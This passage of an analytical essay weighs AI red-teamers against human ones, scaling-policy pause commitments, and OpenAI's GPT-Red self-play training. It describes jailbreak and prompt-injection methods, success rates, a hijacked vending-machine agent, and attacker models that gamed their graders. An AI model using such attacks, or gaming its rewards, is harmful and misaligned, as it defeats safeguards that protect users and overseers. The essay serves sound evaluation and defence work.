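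*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change on the forum LessWrong, acknowledges that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had said explicitly, on more than a dozen occasions, that the company had bound itself to pause, and had told the critic to hold the company to it.

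Anthropic's defenders can point out that it is more honest to drop a promise before it is tested than to leave it in place and break it under pressure. The old policy also had its footnote about reckless rivals, so the promise was never as absolute as many people believed. WPXI reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although Amodei said that no specific security incident or concern had prompted the decision.

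That delay shows that the company is still willing to pause, but it does not fully answer the critics, who wanted a pause they could predict and demand. With an if-then commitment, rivals, employees and governments know in advance what a developer will do, which can make it easier for them to promise the same. They can rely much less on a pause at the company's discretion. A developer that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous could also treat the doubt itself as grounds for stopping, so the ambiguity of the thresholds is a weaker reason than it looks. Anthropic had done something similar when it applied stricter safeguards in cases of doubt, but it could sustain those safeguards, and a long pause would have been a much heavier burden.

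The dispute is therefore mostly about who should enforce the if-then structure. In his November essay, Amodei called for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to the pledge that Anthropic gave up in February, except that it would bind every developer. Such a law would address the argument about competition, at least within the country that passed it. Until one exists, the public has to rely on companies' voluntary promises.

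### No policy treats the crossover as a reason to stop

None of these policies lists better-than-human AI red-teaming as a reason to pause. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves, and Google DeepMind's covers similar dangers. An AI red-teamer that was also good at breaking into computers might reach one of the cyber thresholds, but neither framework counts being better than people at finding jailbreaks as a dangerous ability.

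Anthropic's policy mentions the crossover as a goal. Versions 3.0 and 3.4 both list measures the company plans to take for models that can automate AI research, including improving its internal red-teaming until it finds potential jailbreaks better than all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as set in February 2026, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. The company wanted to prepare for attackers too sophisticated for its existing tests to simulate, including state-sponsored ones with large teams. When Anthropic reached the goal in October 2026, it removed the goal from the roadmap and did not attach a pause to it.

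Treating better red-teaming as progress makes sense, but the policy does not say what Anthropic must do if its AI red-teamer keeps finding serious flaws. The closest it comes is recommending that developers make a strong case that their safeguards are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Anthropic expects to meet this standard but says it cannot guarantee doing so against attackers who continually adapt. If its own AI kept finding new jailbreaks, that would undermine the case, but nothing in the policy would automatically stop a release.

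### Whether a crossover is a reason to pause

A developer could still decide to stop. The argument for stopping is that human red-teaming provides weaker evidence of safety once AI systems find attacks better than humans do, and that a developer without good evidence that a dangerous model is safe should stop until it has some.

Human red-teaming is rarely the only evidence that a model is safe to release. Even for a dangerous model, the developer may also rely on account bans, monitoring and quick repairs, as Anthropic did for its ASL-3 safeguards. An AI red-teamer that finds jailbreaks weakens the case for release, but the extent depends on how well the other measures work against a fast attacker.

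The urgency also depends on when attackers will have a comparable AI, which the developer has to guess.

The developer could quickly get new evidence by running the AI red-teamer against the safeguards it intends to release, and the argument for stopping does not account for this. A thorough search that finds nothing serious would restore the case for release, while finding a reliable way to get dangerous help would be a much stronger reason to stop than the crossover alone. The argument therefore supports a short halt while the developer retests its safeguards, and a longer one only if they fail.

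A longer halt also needs a condition for ending it. If the developer waits until its AI red-teamer finds nothing, it may wait forever, because every repair can leave something else to find. It could instead end the halt once a successful attack requires at least a set amount of time or money.

### Whether rivals make a pause pointless

The most common argument against pausing is that rivals will carry on. The invented example of 100 would-be attackers a year can be used to test it. Suppose they would all use the developer's model if it were available, and its only rival has no safeguards. If the developer withholds its model, some switch to the rival and the rest attempt attacks without an assistant. Withholding the model reduces the number of successful attacks as long as the share who switch is below the limit in the table. The limit is the number of successes the guarded model would add,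 divided by the 2.34 an unguarded one would add.

| Time to find a universal jailbreak in the developer's model | Withholding it reduces misuse if fewer than this share switch |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks | 20% |
| Four weeks | 47% |
| One week | 83% |
| One day | 97% |

The argument about rivals is therefore strongest when the developer's safeguards work well, because withholding the model may drive attackers to a rival's model with weaker safeguards. It is weakest after an AI red-teamer has shown that the safeguards can be broken within a day, since the developer's model is then almost as dangerous as the rival's. The calculations assume that attackers start with whichever model they know best. If they look for the weakest safeguards instead, they are already using the rival's model, and the developer's decision makes little difference to misuse. The calculations also leave out what ordinary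 users lose while they wait.

Besides misuse, the concern is that a developer that stops training falls behind technically. A developer with a three-month lead would lose half of it in a six-week halt unless its rivals slowed down too. WPXI reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" for this reason, and that he put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. The strength of this argument depends on whether the developer is more careful than whoever would overtake it, and companies are poor judges of their own caution. Rivals may also slow down, as OpenAI partly did in 2026.

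### Stopping training and stopping release

Two other objections to pausing are that defenders would lose an AI red-teamer that finds attacks better than humans do, and that safety researchers need the latest models. Both depend on what the developer stops. If it only withholds a model from the public, it can keep testing with its AI red-teamer, and its researchers can study the withheld model. If it also stops testing, or shuts down the computers that its AI red-teamer runs on, it can no longer find out when it is safe to resume.

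A halt to larger training runs has a slower effect, because the developer keeps its current AI red-teamer but does not get a stronger one. Panfilov and colleagues found that attacks succeed less often when the attacker is weak compared with its target. If a developer stopped for long while others continued, its red-teamer might therefore become weaker than those available to outsiders, and its failure to find attacks would again be little evidence of what real attackers could do. A halt of a few weeks is unlikely to have that effect.

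A halt to training can speed up safety research for a short time by freeing staff and computing power that a large training run would use. During its November delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related projects, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. But researchers still need strong models to study problems that appear only in such models.

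A crossover on a jailbreak test is evidence about misuse by outsiders, who can use a model only after the developer releases it or someone steals it. It is therefore a better reason to delay or restrict release than to stop training. Stopping training makes more sense when the danger arises inside the company, for instance because the model might sabotage research or the developer cannot protect it from theft. Withholding the model from the public does little to reduce those risks if employees and automated systems keep using it.

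A developer can also release a model only to some people. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required a model to pass intensive red-teaming before general release, but allowed internal use, safety testing and access for sufficiently trusted users under access controls and monitoring. A developer whose AI red-teamer has broken the public safeguards could still offer the model to vetted laboratories and companies. This would recover some of the lost revenue and leave most would-be attackers without access.

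Delaying the next model does not make the models already on sale any safer. If their safeguards were tested by humans in the same way, the evidence for those safeguards also weakens once AI systems are better than human red-teamers at finding attacks, and anyone with an account can attack these models immediately. A developer that takes the argument for pausing seriously would therefore run its AI red-teamer against the released models first, and restrict or withdraw any that failed.

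## 2025 to spring 2026: automated attackers catch up with people

Before 2025, automated attackers could make far more attempts than people, but skilled people were usually better at getting past good safeguards. Over the next year, several research teams compared the two, and the results depended heavily on what they measured. By early 2025, people who used scripts were solving more of one set of security challenges than people who worked by hand. In the most direct comparison, from October 2025, a large group of people clearly beat an automated attacker, and the best individual beat it narrowly.

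### What it means to outperform people

One attacker can be better than another in at least six ways.

| Measure | What it compares | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenarios broken | How many of a test's scenarios the attacker breaks at least once | More attackers or more attempts raise the share |
| Severity | How much harm the successful attacks could do | Judges may disagree or set a low bar |
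| Time | How long the attacker takes to succeed | Human times may include breaks |
| Cost | Money spent per success | Unpaid volunteers look free |
| Variety | How many different kinds of flaw the attacker finds | Small variations on one attack may look like several flaws |
| Novelty | How many flaws nobody knew about | Developers may keep known flaws secret |

An attacker can do well on one measure and badly on another. For instance, one of the attackers that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 succeeded often but wrote very similar questions.

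The time it takes to break a model is easy to understand, but it depends on what the attackers already know. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, called time a "pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. He compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes and the second in more than seven hours, but the team already knew a public attack that worked on the first model, so the ten minutes did not include discovering it.

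The comparison also depends on whether "people" means the average participant, the best one or the whole group. Suppose 300 people each have an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario. Almost all will fail, but there is a 95% chance that at least one will succeed. The group's result matters most if a developer fears that anyone who finds a jailbreak will publish it, while individual results are more useful if it fears a criminal working alone.

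### People with scripts and people without

Crucible is a website run by the security company Dreadnode, where users practise attacking AI systems. Each challenge hides a "flag", a string of characters that proves the user has solved it. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges involving language models. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used some automation, and 47.6% of those they attacked only by hand. The success rate was 76.9% for users who relied entirely on automation and 63.1% for those who combined it with manual work.

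The study compared people who used scripts with people who worked manually, not AI red-teamers with humans. Mulla and colleagues also had to infer from the logs who had used a script. They first applied simple rules, such as counting any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and language models for less obvious sessions. They think they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

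Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so much of the advantage may have come from more attempts. Users who wrote scripts may also have been more skilled or determined. But people had more reason to write a script when a challenge was hard, which would have lowered the success rate for automation.

When people working by hand succeeded, they took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automation. Mulla and colleagues describe this as 5.2 times faster, although the medians differ by a factor of nearly eight. They warn that the comparison is biased, because someone who can solve a challenge in a minute has no reason to automate it. The study supports the claim that automation solves a larger share of challenges, but because of this bias it provides little evidence about which method is faster on the same challenge.

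### AI models working alone

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 70 Crucible challenges without human help. Each model received the same description and starter code as a human participant. It could write and run Python, read the results and try again for up to 100 steps. The platform checked each flag automatically, so the scores did not depend on anyone's opinion of whether an attack had worked.

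Dawson and colleagues tested twelve models and ran all but one of them ten times on each challenge. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 challenges (61%) at least once and succeeded in 46.9% of its runs. Its success rate was 65.1% on easy challenges, 31.7% on medium ones and 14.0% on hard ones. It succeeded more often at prompt injection (62.0%) than at breaking into the software around a model (26.0%). The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, solved none of the challenges.

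A run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $6.70 on average, or about $14 per success. An hour of skilled red-teaming could earn far more in Anthropic's bug bounty, although the bounty task was much harder than most of these challenges.

Dawson and colleagues also report that models were more than 5,000 times as fast as people on hard challenges. That figure probably exaggerates the difference. Mulla and colleagues measured human times on the same website from a user's first submission to the solution, including any breaks. On one challenge that 85% of users solved, the average manual time was 30.9 hours, presumably because some users left it and came back days later. If Dawson and colleagues counted human time the same way, they compared elapsed time that could span days with minutes of computing.

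People also solved some challenges that no model solved. One was solved by 99 of the 444 people who tried it, and two harder ones by five of 90 and two of 39. However, three models each succeeded in one run out of ten on a challenge that only four of 69 people had solved. People could choose which challenges to try, while the models had to attempt all of them, so the two groups' success rates are not directly comparable. The models also date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may solve more.

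### October 2025: people still ahead

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared people with an automated attacker on the same scenarios. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attackers that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Against one defence, an automated search succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% for a fixed set of attacks.

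The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000. The competition and the automated search shared 29 prompt-injection scenarios.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |
| The other two participants who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

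People as a group broke a clearly larger share of the scenarios than the search did, even though they had only limited information about the targets. The best individual broke about two more scenarios than the search, a difference that could easily be chance. The search beat two of the three people who completed the whole test.

Nasr and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Up to several hundred people usually tried each scenario, while the search ran only once, and the researchers expect that restarting it several times would have helped a lot. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. As a group, they needed fewer queries than the search, but a person takes much longer to write each one, so this does not show that people were quicker or cheaper.

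The competition also shows that a developer can underestimate human attackers by looking only at the success rate per attempt. In one challenge, only about one submission in 500 worked against one of the models, but participants together broke every scenario in the comparison.

Nasr and colleagues concluded that developers could not yet rely entirely on automated attacks and should continue to use human red-teamers. At that point, a person could still break a safeguard that an automated search had failed to break.

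### The gap in ability between attacker and target

AI attackers can improve with every new model, while human ability changes little. To estimate how this affects red-teaming, Panfilov and colleagues paired 22 attacking models with 29 targets, in more than 600 combinations. They tested 50 harmful requests using four automated methods that imitate human tactics. An attacker had up to 25 tries at each request, and they kept the best method's result for each pair.

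They measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score. Success against a target fell as the target's score rose, and fell quickly once the target scored higher than the attacker. They describe the relationship as:

logit(*s*) = *k*[logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)] + *b*

Here *s* is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds, *a* is the attacker's score, *t* is the target's score, and logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. The constant *k* sets how quickly success changes with the gap between attacker and target, and *b* sets the success rate when they have equal scores. Across most targets, the median values were *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79.

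To make a forecast for human red-teamers, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a person would score 89.8%. Their formula then gives these results:

| Target's score | Predicted human success rate |
|---|---|
| 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

If this is right, the same human team would go from breaking most requests to breaking almost none as models improved. An AI red-teamer whose score kept pace with its targets would avoid this decline, so it could overtake people without getting better at breaking any particular model. A model already on the market would become easier to break as new attackers appeared. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that developers retest their released systems whenever someone publishes a much stronger open model.

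The forecast has several limitations. The researchers did not test any people, and an exam score is only an indirect measure of skill at attacking. Attack success correlated most closely with scores in subjects such as psychology, and the researchers suspect that persuasion matters, but a correlation cannot establish this. The four methods also poorly capture how human red-teamers use what they learn from one success on the next problem. Special training could make a model a much better attacker than its exam score suggests, and OpenAI later tried this with GPT-Red.

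Predictions based on ability scores also leave out the quality of a model's safeguards. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted. Davies found that ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and he attributed improvements mainly to developers' work on safeguards. His team needed five hours to get help with biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content, a difference that general ability cannot easily explain.

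These findings may be compatible. Panfilov and colleagues compared models ranging in ability from small open ones to leading commercial ones, while Davies focused on frontier models, where differences in safeguards may matter more. A developer should therefore not assume that a more capable model will be safer.

### Automated attacks in early 2026

In February 2026, UK AISI reported that a fully automated attack had defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which had withstood thousands of hours of human red-teaming. One person had already beaten them, so the result did not put automation ahead of the best human attacker in the share of scenarios broken. But it showed that the failed human attempts were poor evidence of what an automated attacker could do.

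Three months later, Dreadnode published *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), a study of its own automated red-teaming product. The product is an AI agent that takes a goal in ordinary language, chooses from more than 45 known attacks, runs them and writes up the results. In a test on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, the agent ran 674 attacks aimed at 68 harmful goals in about three hours, and the human operator wrote no code.

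The study reports an attack success rate of about 85%, but its breakdown supports much lower figures for serious failures. Only 401 attacks (59.5%) were full jailbreaks, and another 20 drew partial help. The 85% matches the 573 "findings" the system recorded. Subtracting the full and partial jailbreaks from that total leaves 152, exactly the number of findings with low severity, so the headline rate seems to include attacks that the model refused. Only 232 attacks (34.4%) produced findings rated critical. Kimi K2 served as both attacker and judge, so its mistakes could have affected both the attacks and the scoring.

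Dheekonda and colleagues say the agent reduces weeks of work to hours, but they did not time a human team on the same task. They also acknowledge that they did not formally compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. The study is good evidence that an agent can run many known attacks quickly, but not that it finds more serious or more original flaws than a skilled person. Experts may keep their advantage longest in finding original flaws, because the agent works from a catalogue of existing attacks.

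Panfilov and colleagues report that models with safety training typically refuse to take part in red-teaming, so they first removed that training from their attacking models. Developers can do the same with their own models and criminals can do it with open ones, so refusal mainly hinders people who depend on a commercial model, including honest outside testers.

### How stable the human baseline is

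To say that an AI outperforms people, a developer needs a human result for comparison, and that result may depend on the instructions those people were given. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 human exercises and 190 automated methods. The instructions ranged from one sentence to several hundred words. Some named a single danger, while others asked for any bad behaviour. The time or effort allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

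The researchers then took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for people, including one from Anthropic's 2022 study. They rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five open models, 22,500 attacks in total. The attacker and its method stayed the same throughout.

Instructions that described the harm very generally or very specifically worked better than those in between, and short and long instructions worked better than medium-length ones. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns when they used a frontier model as both attacker and target.

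The researchers simulated the attackers, so the results do not show how much the same changes would affect people. They set the kind of harm and the level of detail, but only recorded the length, examples and definitions that came with the five originals, so the effects of those three features are harder to separate. Even so, a human baseline from one exercise is unlikely to be a fixed measure of what people can do. People also respond to pay, fatigue and competition, which the simulations left out.

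Instructions could also bias a comparison between people and AI. Feffer and colleagues found that people often receive rules about what they must not do, while instructions for AI attackers often say that no ethical limits apply. An AI might then win partly because it was allowed to try more. A fair test would give both sides the same rules, and the developer would publish those rules with the scores.

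## July and August 2026: training models against AI attackers

On 15 July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an AI red-teamer trained to attack OpenAI's own models, mainly by prompt injection. OpenAI had already used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. A developer whose AI red-teamer finds more flaws than people do can train its next model to resist those attacks and continue development without a long pause. How much safer this makes the new model depends on whether it also resists other attackers.

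### How self-play works

Developers had long rewarded models for resisting attacks written by people or by ordinary language models. According to the preprint *GPT-Red*, these collections of attacks were too small. Models learned to resist the attacks they had seen and stayed vulnerable to attackers who adapted. In self-play, the attacker improves along with the models it attacks. OpenAI started GPT-Red from a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more common when it earns a reward. Each round of self-play goes as follows:

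1. OpenAI picks an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code, and a model to carry it out, called the defender.
2. It picks one place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as the body of an email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version.
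4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
5. OpenAI inserts the final attack and lets the defender continue with its task.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the defender does what the attack was meant to make it do. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
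7. OpenAI updates both models on the basis of these rewards.

Defenders must finish their tasks as well as resist attacks. An assistant that never opens an email can't be tricked by one, so a defender rewarded only for resisting attacks could learn to ignore every document or refuse every request.

OpenAI also trained GPT-Red on jailbreaks, with a different reward. The attacker's reward rose as the defender's answer came closer to the most harmful possible one, while the defender's fell. This scoring does not discourage needless refusals on its own, so a developer has to test for them separately.

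In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. OpenAI therefore used many defenders with different strengths, which made the attacker look for each one's weakness. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others. In a smaller experiment, OpenAI found that defenders became more robust, and did so faster, when trained against an attacker that kept improving instead of a fixed one.

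Attackers can cheat in this kind of training. They often exploited ambiguous rules, so the grading program marked defenders as having failed when they had done nothing unreasonable. OpenAI improved the grading before it published further results in August.

After GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used it to generate prompt injections and mixed them into GPT-5.6's training alongside its normal tasks. For one test, OpenAI sorted the attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for the evaluation. It also left some sets of tasks out of the training, including all agentic coding tasks, in which a model edits files and runs programs by itself. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these held-out tests, and 89% in the best case.

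### The comparison with people

OpenAI reports in its announcement, also titled *GPT-Red*, that GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The scenarios came from a public competition in late 2025, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its answer to the user.

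The 13% figure is hard to reconcile with the competition's own results. It is too high to be people's success rate per attempt, which ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. It is also too low to be the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded. That share was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 13 of 37 (35%), so it was at least 35% for GPT-5.1. The preprint compares average attack success rates, which suggests that 13% describes a typical human attack. Across all 13 models, about 13% of the attacks people submitted for judging succeeded, though the match may be a coincidence.

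If so, the comparison shows that GPT-Red beats the typical human attack by a wide margin. It is much weaker evidence of whether GPT-Red beats several hundred people working on the same scenarios, a comparison that people clearly won in October 2025. GPT-5.1 was also a poor target for measuring the group, because it was added to the competition late and received fewer attempts than any other model.

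Another difference was that GPT-Red could test its drafts on GPT-5.1 many times before submitting one. People could also experiment first, but they had to write each attempt themselves. In the preprint, GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. Some of GPT-Red's advantage over people therefore came from testing many drafts, and some from its training.

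OpenAI ran GPT-Red on an internal copy of the competition. The comparison is fair only if the copy judged attacks as strictly as the original, including the requirement to hide the harm, and ran GPT-5.1 with the same settings. In the competition, GPT-5.1 ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have made it easier to attack.

GPT-5.1 was several versions old by July 2026. Against GPT-5.6, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded in the same scenarios. OpenAI also replayed the human attacks from 2025 on GPT-5.6, and none worked, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. But people had written those attacks for older models. A fair comparison between people and GPT-Red would need a new group of people who could study GPT-5.6 and adapt their attacks to it.

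The test also covered only attacks in which the attacker controls one piece of material and the model reads it once. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over a conversation, which people carry out easily, and at attacks that use images. OpenAI still employs human red-teamers, and sometimes has GPT-Red find variations on an attack that a person invented. This would make sense even after AI systems become better than people at finding attacks, because a person can supply a new idea and the AI can then explore it far more thoroughly.

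OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working product, an AI agent made by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. This is good evidence that its attacks can work outside a benchmark, but it does not show that GPT-Red is better than people, because OpenAI does not report a human attempt at the same goals.

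### A disputed discovery

OpenAI's researchers also claimed that GPT-Red had invented a new class of attack. After MIT Technology Review published its article, an outside team told the magazine that it had developed a very similar attack at about the same time. The team's work was part of a winning entry in a hackathon that OpenAI had launched in August 2025. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the team first mentioned theirs in a blog post, and added an acknowledgement of the team's work to its preprint.

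Outsiders cannot easily check OpenAI's dates, because GPT-Red was then an internal project. But people were clearly not far behind. Dziemian and colleagues report that the most successful strategy in the 2025 competition had the same name as GPT-Red's attack, and that participants used it nearly 14,000 times. GPT-Red may well have discovered the attack independently, which would still be useful to a developer, but the episode is weaker evidence that AI red-teamers find flaws people cannot. It also suggests that relying on secrecy is risky, because others may already know an attack that a developer's AI finds in private.

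### What the robustness figures measure

OpenAI reports that on its hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who tries to override rules set by an application's developer. Indirect injections, the more familiar kind, are hidden in material such as emails or web pages.

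OpenAI also reports in the announcement that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections against Sol succeed. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* adds that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeed. That figure matches the rate for indirect injections in an August update to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) puts that rate at 3.77% and stresses that such percentages are the share of attempts that succeed in OpenAI's tests, not the probability of a real breach.

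Several other figures for the same models are much higher or lower, mainly because they come from different attacks.

| Result for GPT-5.6 | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | Share of GPT-Red's queries in which a direct injection succeeded against Sol |
| 3.77% | Share of GPT-Red's queries in which an indirect injection succeeded against Sol |
| Under 23% | Success of some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, over 90% of which had worked on GPT-5 |
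| 11% to just under 50% | Success of attacks in the tests that OpenAI kept out of training |
| 0% | Success of human attacks from the 2025 competition, replayed without changes |

The figures of under 23% and up to 50% are probably the more useful warning for a developer, because a serious attacker would reuse whatever had worked best before. But OpenAI ran the indirect tests without the additional safeguards its models have in normal use, so real attackers should succeed less often than GPT-Red did.

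### Why a low rate can still be too high

Attackers can usually try again. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 0.05% success rate has about a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. At a success rate of 3.8%, that chance passes 50% after 18 attempts and reaches about 98% after 100.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. OpenAI calculates its rates by dividing GPT-Red's successes by all its queries to the defender, including early drafts. A rate of 0.05%, or one success in 2,000 queries, could mean that GPT-Red breaks every scenario after about 2,000 queries, so a patient attacker always gets in. It could also mean that GPT-Red breaks only one scenario in 100, with 5% of queries succeeding there and none elsewhere, so nearly all the scenarios are safe.

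*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from a different benchmark of indirect injections. These include success rates for one attempt and for up to 15, which makes it possible to check the formula.

| Model | One attempt | Predicted for 15 if independent | Measured for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
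| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula overestimates the success rate every time, and for Sol it predicts nearly twice the measured rate. This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose that 14% of attempts succeed in 22% of scenarios, and that none succeed in the rest. One attempt would then work about 3% of the time and 15 attempts about 20% of the time, as measured. Another 85 attempts would raise the success rate only to 22%, because the attacker would already have broken nearly every scenario that can be broken. The formula predicts 96% after the same 100 attempts.

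So the 98% calculated for GPT-5.6 may be far too high for an average scenario. It is less misleading for an attacker who can choose which scenarios to attack, because they would concentrate on the weak ones. In the example, five attempts at a weak scenario have a better than even chance of producing at least one success. A developer should therefore publish how many scenarios an attacker eventually breaks, along with the average success rate per attempt. To estimate the risk as Clymer and colleagues propose, the developer would also need to know how much time or money an attacker spends on each success.

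### Whether the defence fits only one attacker

A model trained on GPT-Red's attacks could become very good at resisting GPT-Red but remain vulnerable to other attackers. There is some evidence for this. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, each new model was harder to break than the last. On the benchmark that Schneier quotes, however, attackers broke GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, hardly less often than GPT-5.5 (20.8%). They broke Claude Opus 5, the most robust model from another developer, only 2.0% of the time.

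The robustness ranking of the three GPT-5.6 models also depends on the attacker. GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded slightly more often against Sol than against the cheaper versions, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%). On the other benchmark, Sol was clearly the most robust, while attacks succeeded 30.4% of the time against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. A buyer who looked only at the GPT-Red results might choose Luna, the model most vulnerable to the other attacks.

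The gains did not extend to jailbreaks either. In OpenAI's own tests, in which attackers adapted over a conversation, Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI called these results directional and was still changing the test, and according to the preprint, GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks. But a developer worried that its model could help someone with biological weapons would learn little from GPT-5.6's progress on prompt injection.

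Other results suggest that the defence also works against attacks from sources other than GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 resisted the human attacks from 2025, and on OpenAI's test of known injections in search and other tools, resistance rose from 70% for GPT-5.4 to 91% for Sol. The two sets of tests used different scenarios and judges, so they may not measure quite the same thing. The training appears to have produced a real improvement, but its breadth is uncertain. A developer could learn more by testing the model with attackers that played no part in its training, and could keep a second AI red-teamer for that purpose alone.

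### What the training costs

OpenAI used about as much computing power for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. It calls this the largest documented safety training run. Separately, it used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (about 80 years on a single GPU) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Few developers could afford either, and those that can must repeat much of the work as their models change.

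The cost also keeps some attackers from copying GPT-Red. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of its creators, told MIT Technology Review that nobody could copy it easily, though states and rival companies might be able to.

Training against attackers could also make a model refuse more legitimate requests. OpenAI says that this did not happen with GPT-5.6, and that the model kept its normal abilities. The reward for finishing tasks should have this effect. This is the company's own measurement, but ordinary users would quickly notice a large change. Other safeguards on the same models do interfere with legitimate use. OpenAI says that Sol's safeguards against cyberattacks block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and that they can inconvenience harmless users. These users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

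The attacker is dangerous. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it sells, so that customers get models that resist attacks but haven't learned to make them. It still has to protect GPT-Red from thieves, who would gain a tool that breaks nearly every model it was tested on up to GPT-5.5. The tool might also work on rivals' models. Dziemian and colleagues found that the human attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in their competition, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. An AI red-teamer that learns on well-defended models could therefore do even more damage to poorly defended ones.

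Keeping GPT-Red internal also prevents outsiders from checking OpenAI's results. As a compromise, OpenAI could share the attacks but not GPT-Red itself. Dziemian and colleagues did something similar with the human attacks. They gave each developer the data on its own models and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes that test AI.

### Classifiers, access and permissions

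Training doesn't stop every attack, so developers put other safeguards around the model. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 include classifiers that monitor the internal activity of Sol and Terra and can stop an answer partway through. OpenAI also scans certain conversations, runs automated searches for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and reserves the most sensitive abilities in biology and cybersecurity for trusted users.

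The table shows what additional layers could achieve if each stopped 90% of the attacks that reached it. It starts from GPT-Red's 3.77% success rate against Sol and assumes that attempts are independent and that the layers fail independently.

| Safeguards | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
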